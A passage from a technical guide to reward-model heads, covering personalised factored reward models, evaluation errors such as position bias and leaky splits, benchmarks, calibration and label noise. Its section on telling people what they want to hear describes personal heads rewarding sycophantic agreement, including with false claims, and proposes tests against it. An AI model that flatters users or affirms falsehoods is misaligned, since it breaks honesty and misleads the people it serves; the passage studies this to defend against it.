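A head fitted to everyone's comparisons learns an average preference, which may suit nobody. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, brevity and detail. The ideal weights are (1, −1) for 60 per cent of people and (−1, 1) for the other 40 per cent. If the first response in a pair is briefer and less detailed, with difference vector (1, −1), the first group picks it with probability σ(2), or 88 per cent, and the second group with probability 12 per cent. Together they pick it 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 58 per cent of the time.

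The best margin for a shared head is therefore log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.31, given by weights of about (0.15, −0.15). That head correctly predicts 58 per cent of the labels on such pairs, while a separate head for each group would correctly predict 88 per cent. If the groups were equal in size, the shared weights would be zero, so the head would ignore length even though everyone cares about it.

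The shared prediction of 58 per cent is less accurate for the minority, whose true probability is 46 points away, than for the majority, whose true probability is 30 points away. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that the minority's error is larger in general, and that it grows as the majority grows. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when there are many responses to rank, a single reward model in effect applies the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Labellers can then gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in other elections.

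### A shared basis and a few weights per person

Fitting a separate head for each person takes too many labels. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, each head has 4,096 weights, and few people will label more than a few dozen comparisons. A factored reward model assumes that people differ in only a few ways. It computes a person's score in three steps:

1. The frozen backbone turns the prompt and response into an embedding h.
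2. A shared matrix V, with K columns, turns h into K base scores, Vᵀh. Each column is a linear head, and together the columns form the basis.
3. Person u has K weights, w_u, and their score is r_u = w_u · (Vᵀh).

The score also equals (V w_u) · h, so each person still has a linear head on the embedding, but that head has only K free parameters. With K = 8 and 1,000 people, the model has 32,768 shared parameters and 8,000 personal ones, compared with 4.1 million for separate heads. The K directions are learned from the comparisons, whereas the five heads of Multi-Head ProbeRM correspond to qualities its developers named in advance.

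Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss and scores each comparison with the weights of the person who labelled it, so the data need an anonymous identifier for each labeller. Because the loss depends on the product of V and w_u, it is no longer convex, and the result can depend on the starting values.

Adding a new person is easier. The developer keeps V fixed and turns each of the person's difference vectors d into K numbers, Vᵀd. Fitting w_u is then a convex logistic regression with K unknowns. For example, if K = 2 and the person's three comparisons become (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), as in the earlier worked example, a penalty of 0.1 gives w_u = (0.67, 1.43).

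### Three versions from 2025

Three papers proposed this design at about the same time in 2025: *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues); *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues), whose method is called PReF; and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues).

| | LoRe | PReF | Reward-feature model |
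|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part | Linear map on a frozen embedding | Network built on Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters | All of Gemma 1.1 2B, with up to 128 output features |
| Personal weights | Positive or zero, adding up to 1 | Any sign, with an L2 penalty | Any sign |
| Training | Basis and weights together | The same, starting from a factorised table of labels | Features and weights together |
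| Comparisons from a new person | About 4 to 50 | 10 to 20, chosen actively | 10 to 30 |
| Reported result for new people | 71% accuracy on PRISM, against 61% for a shared head | 83% win rate over unpersonalised responses after 10 answers | 71% accuracy after 10 comparisons, against 63% for a shared model |

A bug produced LoRe's high accuracy on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The result would have been remarkable, since each new person supplied only about four comparisons. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a head could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. When both responses had the same format, accuracy fell from about 98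 per cent to about 59, no better than the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. In private correspondence, the LoRe team attributed the discrepancy with their published figures to this bug.

LoRe also reported gains from 86 to 93 per cent on PersonalLLM, whose simulated people are mixtures of ten reward models, and from 60 to 66 per cent on summaries labelled by real workers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reran LoRe with a different backbone, trained in full. In that test, LoRe scored 89.0 per cent on PersonalLLM, below the shared model's 90.4. The two tied on PRISM, and LoRe was 1 to 2 points ahead on the summaries.

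PReF starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and training refines them. This works only if many people label the same pairs, which is rare in real data, so Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used language models to simulate people. They choose each question for a new person by the same logic as D-optimal design, and 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

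Twenty-eight volunteers also tested PReF. Each answered 15 questions, then compared 15 ordinary GPT-4o responses with versions rewritten to suit that volunteer. The volunteers preferred the rewritten versions 67 per cent of the time. The study had no control in which volunteers saw responses rewritten for somebody else, so part of the gain may come from changes that most people like.

Barreto and colleagues simulated people who like or dislike each of 13 measurable features, such as sentence length or the share of adverbs. For a new person, accuracy was 55 per cent after one comparison, 59 after five, 71 after ten and 77 after thirty. The shared model scored 63, so it is the better choice for someone who has labelled five comparisons or fewer.

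Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal heads on the features of the shared model, whose training data did not identify who made each comparison. Ten comparisons barely improved these heads. The researchers conclude that the features must come from training that distinguishes people. This is plausible, but each head had 1,024 weights, far too many to learn from ten comparisons.

### Keeping the uncertainty in a person's weights

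After four comparisons, many sets of weights fit a person about equally well, yet LoRe and PReF keep only one. Lee and colleagues instead describe each person by a Gaussian, with the best guess at their preferences as its mean and the uncertainty of that guess as its spread. A small network turns each of the person's comparisons into a Gaussian, and these are multiplied to get the person's Gaussian, so more precise estimates have more influence. For example, an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 3 with a standard deviation of 2 combine to give a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.89. Each shared direction also has its own Gaussian, and directions whose Gaussians are closer to the person's get more weight.

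The method also makes predictions more cautious when the directions disagree. If m is the weighted average of the base margins and s² is their weighted variance, the predicted probability is

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

If someone puts equal weight on two directions with margins of 4 and 0 for a pair, then m = 2 and s² = 4, and the correction lowers the prediction from 88 to 78 per cent. The correction only partly reflects uncertainty, because it would be just as large for someone who had shown over hundreds of comparisons that they care equally about both directions.

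On the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, the method reached 95.3 per cent, compared with 90.4 for the shared model. The gains with real people were smaller, from 60.9 to 62.9 per cent on the summaries and from 60.1 to 61.8 on PRISM. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies on PRISM fell from 8.4 to 2.7 points. Once the backbone has processed a new person's comparisons, computing their weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit them by gradient descent.

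The two models differ in loss and architecture as well as in personal weights. Finding out how much the personal weights contribute to accuracy would require giving everyone the same weights and measuring accuracy again.

### Separating common from personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to allow exactly this test. They write each person's weights as

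w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is the person's deviation from it. A penalty keeps the deviations small unless the comparisons support them. Weights can be negative, which lets two people with opposite tastes share one direction. On simulated people with a single direction, this method was right 89 per cent of the time, while LoRe, whose weights cannot be negative, was right 51 per cent of the time.

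The real data came from 200 people in Community Alignment, a five-country preference dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The pretrained reward model got 64 per cent of held-out comparisons right, LoRe got 61 and the new method got 67. Setting every person's deviation δ_u to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the whole gain came from the common weights. Removing the penalty on the deviations or testing only the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons made no difference. For 60 new people, the common weights alone scored 66.6 per cent. Fitting deviations lowered this to 65.4 with five comparisons and 66.1 with fifty.

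To check that the method could detect personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial ones in the PRISM embeddings, giving two groups opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 comparisons per person, personal heads scored 88 per cent and a shared head scored 57 per cent. Fifteen comparisons were therefore enough to detect a strong preference, but the method could still have missed weaker or more scattered ones.

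The planted test also can't show whether the embeddings contain people's real tastes, because the researchers put the preference there themselves. The frozen backbone was a reward model trained to predict one common score, and this training may have discarded what distinguishes one person from another. That would fit Barreto and colleagues' result with shared features. It may also be why Lee and colleagues, who trained the backbone, still found a small gain on PRISM. Some of the disagreement may also be labelling error, which no personal head can predict.

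Before deploying personal heads, a developer can test each person's head on that person's held-out comparisons, alongside the common head and the head of another person chosen at random. If the three heads do about equally well, the personal weights aren't worth keeping.

### Reading the directions

To label each direction, Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. GPT-4 produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled the traits the researchers had used to create their simulated people. This is encouraging, but real people's preferences may not separate into such clear traits.

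In general, the individual columns of V have no fixed meaning. Suppose one column measures brevity and another warmth, and a person has weights (1, 1). If we replace the columns with brevity plus warmth and brevity minus warmth, and the weights with (1, 0), every score stays the same, so both versions fit the comparisons equally well. The person's complete head, V w_u, is the same in both.

Even a complete head can be hard to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the common head separately to two halves of their labellers. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92, but the weight vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. They also compared the common head with directions for concepts such as confidence and repetition, which they found from pairs of texts written by a language model. When a different model wrote the texts, the new direction for repetition had a cosine similarity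 of −0.25 with the old one, so the two were weakly opposed.

### People unlike the labellers

A new person's head has to be a combination of the K shared directions. If the original labellers never disagreed about humour, there may be no direction for it, and someone who cares mainly about humour will get a poor head however many comparisons they label. For this reason, *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that labellers have to differ along the directions that could change which response is best, and that demographic variety alone is not enough.

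Barreto and colleagues tested a milder mismatch, in which the labellers liked each feature more or less often than the new people did. Accuracy fell for both the personal and shared models, but much more for the shared one. PReF did worse in Lee and colleagues' rerun on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, scoring 94.4 per cent for people in the training data but 81.1 for new people, well below the shared model's 90.5.

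Recruiting more labellers helps more than getting extra labels from the same ones. If m people each label n comparisons, Barreto and colleagues' bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss over the whole population shrinks roughly like

√((A/n + B)/m),

where A is the variance of the loss within one person's comparisons and B is the variance between people. Increasing n reduces only the first term. If A and B are equal, spreading 10,000 comparisons over 10,000 people makes the bound about seven times smaller than collecting 100 from each of 100 people. But one comparison reveals little about a person's weights, so in practice it is probably better to collect several from each of many people.

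### Telling people what they want to hear

A personal head can reward agreement with the person even if no direction in the basis measures agreement. Suppose one direction separates left-wing from right-wing answers. If a person keeps choosing answers that match their politics, fitting shifts the weight on that direction toward their side, and best-of-n sampling will favour answers they already agree with, including false ones.

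On average, people only weakly prefer responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how much responses validated what the user had said. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred response was more validating in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less validating in 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some individuals may still choose the more validating response nearly every time, and their personal heads would reward validation most.

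Personalising through the prompt does increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement. Neither study measured the effect of a fitted head. Eldagla and colleagues found no significant link between their common head and a direction for sycophancy, but they did not check real people's individual heads. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight personalisation methods and found that personalising could also make models up to 20 per cent less safe.

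Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that personal reward models could encourage sycophancy and echo chambers. They recommend separating differences of taste from denial of facts when collecting comparisons. They point out that best-of-n can only choose among responses the policy generates, so if these are all accurate, the head mostly affects style. This protection weakens as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a flattering falsehood. It also doesn't apply when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

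As another safeguard, the factored design lets a developer add a separate accuracy score to the basis and give it the same weight for everyone, so that personal comparisons can't lower that weight. To test the result, the developer can write prompts in which the user makes a false claim, give each prompt one response that agrees and one that corrects the claim, and count how often the personal head prefers the agreeing response when the common head does not.

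## Testing a trained head

A head can order all its training comparisons correctly without learning anything that applies to new ones, so testing starts with comparisons held out from training. Accuracy on these is easy to measure, but small mistakes in the test can inflate it, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the head will pick good responses in use.

### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. If n comparisons are independent and the true accuracy is p, the standard error is

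√(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. For a head with 62 per cent accuracy, that is 4.3 points either way with 500 comparisons and 1.1 points with 8,000.

Comparisons that share a prompt are not independent, so this formula makes the interval too narrow. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore draws whole prompts at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Repeating this 10,000 times gives 10,000 accuracies, and the interval spans the middle 95 per cent of them.

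To compare two heads, a developer should test both on the same comparisons and calculate a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. If the heads disagree on 10 per cent of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point. Treating the results as if they came from separate samples would give 2.2 points and could hide a real improvement. Wrong labels in the test set limit the accuracy that any head can appear to reach.

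### Simple baselines

A head's accuracy of 60 per cent is unimpressive if always picking the longer response gets 58 per cent. The developer should use the training data to decide whether this baseline should pick the longer or the shorter response, because people don't always prefer longer ones. On the four sets of pairs that Nandakishore used, picking the longer response was correct only 42 to 47 per cent of the time, so picking the shorter one would have been a better baseline.

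*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested several baselines on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Picking the longer response was right 51.8 per cent of the time. A logistic regression on differences in length and hidden-state size reached 52.9 per cent, and a linear head on the hidden states beat the regression by 8.6 percentage points.

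A head can beat the length rule and still rely partly on length. A simple check is to measure accuracy separately on comparisons where the chosen response is longer and on those where it is shorter. RM-Bench, a public benchmark, applies a similar check to style. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in its easy pairs, and the wrong answer does in its hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores in which one reward model with 27 billion parameters falls from 88.9 per cent on easy pairs to 42.1 on hard ones. Guessing would get 50, so style evidently outweighs correctness in that model's scores. The best model in the same table gets 97.6 and 93.5.

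The baseline for a yes-or-no test is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. Nandakishore tested whether CLM, an open model that judges answers by the similarity of embeddings, could tell if responses contained hallucinations. It got 58.1 per cent right, significantly better than a coin flip, but only because it gave every response the same label.

### How 95 per cent became 65

Kirin's study shows how badly testing on held-out comparisons can go wrong. The backbone was a frozen Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the tokens after each pass.

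The first version of the study, from April 2026, reported 84.5 per cent accuracy for a linear head on difference vectors and 95.2 per cent for a 4.7-million-parameter network that processed both responses together. In version 3, from November 2026, Kirin corrected these figures to 61.5 and 64.7 per cent. The original tests lacked two controls, and the partial correction in version 2 lacked a third control.

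The larger network's error came from the order of the responses. Its score s(A, B) is positive if it ranks A, the first response in its input, above B. Kirin had trained it with the responses in random order but always put the chosen response first in testing. Rerunning that test gave an accuracy of 94.9 per cent, but putting the chosen response second gave 19.2 per cent. In 75.8 per cent of pairs, the network ranked the first response higher in both orders.

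Scoring both orders separates the effect of content from the effect of position. With c for the chosen response and r for the rejected one,

content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

position = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)].

If s(c, r) is 1.5 and s(r, c) is 1.1, the content part is 0.2 and the position part is 1.3. The network slightly favours the chosen response and strongly favours whichever response comes first. The corrected accuracy is the share of pairs whose content part is positive.

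| Passes through the training data | Accuracy, chosen response first | Accuracy, both orders | Average position part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0 | 63.7 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6 | 65.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0 | 65.3 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 65.3 | −0.12 |

In version 1, Kirin attributed the apparent peak after two passes to a well-timed learning-rate schedule. The peak was caused entirely by a bias toward the first response, which grew and then disappeared. Kirin had earlier checked for this bias by swapping the responses in 100 pairs, but the check missed it. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, which looked healthy, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation.

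A head that scores each response separately largely avoids bias from the order of the responses. When Nandakishore reversed the order, the decisions of a reward model of this kind changed in 0.2 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a language model prompted to pick the better answer.

The linear head's 84.5 per cent test accuracy came from a bad split. Kirin had turned each pair into two rows, d and −d, and divided the rows at random between training and testing. Because w · (−d) = −(w · d), a head that gets one row right also gets the other right. Much of the test set therefore repeated the training data with the signs reversed. A count of the pairs with rows on both sides of the split would reveal this problem, because it should be zero. If several pairs share a prompt, the number of prompts that appear on both sides should also be zero.

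The bad split made another head look worse than chance. This head labelled single responses as chosen or rejected, and 74 per cent of the test responses had their partner in the training data. Partners share a conversation but have opposite labels, so a head that had memorised features of the conversation tended to mislabel the test response. The head got 21.75 per cent right on the bad split, compared with 54.9 per cent after Kirin split the data by pair.

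The third error lowered the accuracy. In HH-RLHF, the two texts in a pair differ only in the final reply. Version 2 cut texts to their first 384 tokens, which removed that reply from many long conversations. After the cut, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs had identical inputs, including 34 that were already identical in full. Each of these 649 pairs had a score of exactly zero, which the test counted as wrong. The head was right on 61.5 per cent of the other 7,351 pairs, which is 56.5 per cent of all 8,000. Giving the ties half credit raises the overall accuracy to 60.6 per cent.

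The remedy is to truncate from the left, which keeps the end of the text, and to count the pairs whose inputs are still identical. If the start of the prompt matters, a developer can instead reserve some of the token limit for it. Nandakishore keeps up to 512 tokens of the prompt, splits the rest of the limit equally between the responses, and keeps the end of each text.

### Whether preference is stored as a comparison

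In version 1, Kirin took the gap between 84.5 and 21.75 per cent as evidence that the language model stores preference as a comparison between two responses rather than as a property of each one. A linear head on difference vectors can't show this, because its margin w · d is always one response's score minus the other's. A linear head trained on single responses ranks pairs in the same way, and the two heads differ only in how w is fitted. On the corrected test, they scored 61.5 and 60.8 per cent, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 1.7 points.

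Kirin trained one nonlinear network to score each response separately and another to read both together, averaging over the two orders. The first was right 64.9 per cent of the time and the second 65.6 per cent. The interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so the result was unresolved under the rule Kirin had fixed in advance. Two further comparisons, one with all four passes and one with another version of Ouro, gave differences of −0.3 and 0.0 points. This suggests that scoring responses separately loses little accuracy. The network that scored them separately was 2.3 points more accurate than a linear head on the same inputs.

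### Calibration

A head is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the comparisons where it gives its preferred response a 70 per cent chance of winning, people should agree with it in 70 per cent. To measure this, a developer sorts the comparisons into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) · |accuracy_k − confidence_k|,

where n_k is the number of comparisons in bin k. A head that averages 90 per cent confidence in a bin but is right 70 per cent of the time has an error of 0.20 there.

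The usual fix is temperature scaling, which replaces σ(margin) with σ(margin/T), where T minimises the loss on comparisons set aside for choosing it. With T = 2, a margin of 4 gives a probability of 88 per cent instead of 98. For a linear head, this is the same as dividing every weight by T, so the ranking doesn't change.

CLM's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23 to 40 points on Nandakishore's six benchmarks. A single temperature of 20.1, the highest value the search allowed, reduced the calibration error to between 0.03 and 0.06. But CLM's judgments were still poor. Nandakishore tried keeping its confident decisions and sending the rest to a stronger model, but had to send at least 92 per cent of the items to keep 97 per cent of the stronger model's accuracy.

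A head that gives every pair a 50 per cent chance can be perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone does not show whether a head's confidence is informative. A developer can check this by dropping the least certain comparisons and measuring accuracy on the rest. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diffusion Reward Models*, using a small head that sits on a frozen backbone and produces a range of possible scores for each response. Dropping the least certain 30 per cent of one set of helpfulness comparisons raised accuracy from 80.8 to 88.1 per cent.

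### Unfamiliar data

Held-out comparisons from the training dataset have the same kinds of prompts, responses and labellers as the training comparisons. To see how much this matters, Nandakishore trained new heads on CLM's frozen backbone with 10,000 public comparisons. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a fully trained reward model of the same size.

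| Test | New heads, frozen backbone | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons from the same dataset | 76.4 | – |
| RewardBench | 52.1 | 97.6 |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 64.7 | 95.0 |
| RM-Bench | 53.9 | 92.3 |
| JudgeBench | 53.5 | 76.4 |

On RewardBench, the new heads scored 2.8 points lower than the ones supplied with CLM, although a developer who ran only the first test would have expected a useful head. The backbone is probably part of the problem, since heads trained on other frozen backbones have done much better.

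Full training doesn't guarantee good results on unfamiliar data either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on whether an assistant should use what it remembers about a user. The model got 52.9 per cent right, less than the 55.0 per cent it would have got by always giving the more common answer. It picked the response that used remembered information in 81 per cent of comparisons, while people picked it in 45 per cent.

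### RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks are a convenient source of unfamiliar data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70 per cent are questions that people had asked language models and that earlier tests had not used. The last column gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the paper's table.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise | Leading model |
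|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Responses without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Responses that obey a rule such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Correct solutions | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | When to comply and when to refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Responses that stay on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally correct answers | 81.2 |

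In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25 per cent. This is harder than judging pairs. If the three comparisons were independent, a model with 80 per cent pairwise accuracy would get all three right only 51 per cent of the time. In practice they are not independent, because they share the correct response. The new heads on CLM got 64.7 per cent of pairs right and 38.7 per cent of the groups of four, compared with the 27 per cent expected if the comparisons were independent.

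The Ties prompts are questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The head should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

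The highest score in recent published comparisons is 90.7, from *Open Rubric System* (2026). This system gives a large language model, Qwen3-235B, a set of written principles and has it derive criteria for each pair of responses before it judges the pair. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is still the best of the reward models that output a single score, at 84.1. *PoEM* (2026) reports scores of 61 to 76 for smaller models from the same family. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

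Small heads score lower. Wang, He and colleagues trained a head on 273,000 comparisons, and it scored 65.7. Its frozen backbone came from an existing reward model, so the backbone had already been trained on preferences. That reward model scored 62.9 with its original head. The larger Multi-Head ProbeRM scored 69.5.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The most direct test of a head for best-of-n is to use it that way. The developer lets the head choose among the policy's responses to held-out prompts, and has people or an automatic check judge the picks. A useful summary is

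share of the possible gain = (selected − random) / (best available − random).

Suppose a random response is correct 40 per cent of the time, at least one of 16 responses is correct for 80 per cent of prompts, and the response the head picks from the 16 is correct 58 per cent of the time. The head has then achieved 45 per cent of the possible gain over random choice. This test is useful even when a head does well on a benchmark, because two heads with the same benchmark score can perform differently in use.

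Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result was 0.87. The benchmark's factuality domain was the best single predictor.

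Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the top-scoring reward models did much worse, and these had started from a different model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO.

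This happened even with closely related models. Some of the failing reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from the same base model as the Tulu policy. A likely reason is that the benchmark's responses come from 20 models, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model scores the policy's own responses, which keep changing. A reward model with the same starting point as the policy may represent those responses better. Malik and colleagues show that the mismatch matters, but they don't test this explanation. They also cite a 2025 finding by Razin and others that results depend on how much the scores vary across a policy's responses, which accuracy doesn't measure.

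One recommendation is for developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's starting model, rather than use the finished reward model. A head on the policy's own hidden states already shares that starting model, but its training prompts still need to match the policy's.

### Inspecting what a head has learned

The weight vector w of a linear head is the only direction in the embedding that affects the score. The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this fact to follow the score through the backbone. At each layer, it takes the dot product of w and the last token's hidden state for both responses, then computes the difference. At the last layer, this difference is the margin.

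In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which has 32 layers, the difference reached half its final size about 90 per cent of the way through. Earlier layers may still hold the information, because the head's weights fit the last layer and an earlier layer may represent the same qualities in other directions. Training a separate head for each layer is a better test, and Li and colleagues' heads did best below the last layer.

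The library also splits the final score into the amounts that each part of the backbone adds, but a large contribution doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the score. In one helpfulness comparison, the last layer's feed-forward block added 5.6 units, but replacing its output with the output for the other response barely changed the score. Doing the same in the first layer changed the score by 30 units. Across only three comparisons for each of two reward models, the average rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing its output was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other.

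Nadaf also compared w with concept directions found from contrasting texts. In the Skywork model, w had a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the confidence direction and 0.25 with the hedging direction. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so the two directions probably share some other feature of the texts. A more reliable method is to change one thing in each of several hundred real responses, such as adding flattery, and measure how the score changes. The library includes tests of this kind, but supplies only one to three examples per bias.

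In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine the embedding instead of the head. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they freeze the reward model and train a new linear classifier to sort responses into two classes in the easy version, such as harmful and harmless, or three in the hard version. An 8-billion-parameter General Preference Model averaged 79.6 per cent on the easy version and 67.0 on the hard one, compared with 75.2 and 62.0 for a Llama baseline of the same size.

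Some of these accuracies also need a baseline. Five different reward models scored exactly 90.9 per cent on the easy complexity task, which suggests that their classifiers gave the more common label every time.

Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy with PPO. In each dimension, the reward models' accuracy on MRMBench had a correlation above 0.8 with the policies' win rates. The reward models differed only in which of two Llama models they were built on and in how many comparisons they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000. More data could have improved both accuracy and win rate, so the correlation may be weaker among more varied reward models.

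If the backbone is frozen, MRMBench results don't depend on which head the developer fits. Developers can therefore use the benchmark to help choose a backbone or layer, but not to find out which qualities a particular head rewards.

### What a report on a head should state

- The backbone, the layer, the method of combining tokens, and the type and size of the head.
- The number of comparisons and prompts, and who or what supplied the labels.
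- The number of pairs and prompts that appear in both the training and test data, which should be zero.
- The token limit, the end of the text that truncation removes, and the number of test pairs with identical inputs.
- Pairwise accuracy with a 95 per cent confidence interval that allows for shared prompts, counting ties as half. If the head reads both responses together, the accuracy should cover both orders.
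- The accuracy of a length rule fitted on the training data, and the head's accuracy when the chosen response is the shorter one.
- The calibration error before and after temperature scaling, and the data used to set the temperature.
- Accuracy on at least one dataset with different prompts and labellers.
- Best-of-n results for a named policy and several values of n, judged independently of the head, alongside random choice and the best available response.
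- Any choice of layer, penalty or stopping point that the developer made after seeing the test results.

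## What wrong labels do to a head

Some of the labels used to train and test a head are wrong. Random errors mainly shrink its margins, while errors that follow a pattern can make it rank responses in the wrong order. The remedies also depend on the kind of error.

### Careless errors, close calls, bias and disagreement

Careless errors, such as misclicks and lapses of attention, can affect any comparison. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models them with one flip rate for the whole dataset. It models close calls separately, with labellers choosing the better response with probability σ(α · gap), where the gap is the true difference in score. With α = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, so the loss already allows for errors on close calls. With α = 0.5, labellers are less certain and the head learns half the true margin for every pair, but it still ranks the responses in the same order.

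Systematic bias is more harmful because a head can fit it perfectly, as in the earlier case of labellers who skim. If labellers favour long answers, more labels only reinforce that bias in the head.

When people really disagree, neither label is wrong. M. J. Zhang and others found that preferences diverged for systematic reasons in over 30 per cent of examples (cited in Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). Treating the minority's labels as errors would remove real preferences from the data.

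Real datasets mix these problems, so some researchers simulate several at once. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses simulated labellers that weight some moments of a recording more than others, choose partly at random, skip pairs in which both recordings are poor, mark close pairs as ties, and sometimes reverse their answer by mistake. Software can also cause wrong labels. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

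### How common wrong labels are

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated label error rates in five public datasets with Cleanlab. This program flags an item when a classifier that was not trained on it confidently predicts a label different from the one in the dataset.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
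| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The last two figures are probably much too high. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training comparisons, so the 321,600 items must be single responses. Whether a response was chosen depends on the response it was compared with, which the classifier did not have. In Kirin's corrected test, a head that labelled single HH-RLHF responses was right only 54.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that weak will disagree with many correct labels. The low figures may be underestimates, because a classifier that has learned the labellers' bias won't flag biased labels.

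Agreement between people gives another estimate of the error rate. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF labels about 63 per cent of the time, which Wu takes to mean that 10 to 15 per cent of the labels are wrong. The calculation used earlier for the InstructGPT labellers, applied to the same figure, would put the error rate at about a quarter. Neither calculation separates errors from honest disagreement.

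### What random flips do to the margin

Suppose people prefer response A with probability p, and careless errors then reverse a share e of the labels at random. A gets the label if people choose it and the label survives, or if they choose B and the label flips. The probability that A gets the label is therefore

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, q is 0.74. The margin that fits the labels best falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Subtracting a half from both sides of the formula gives

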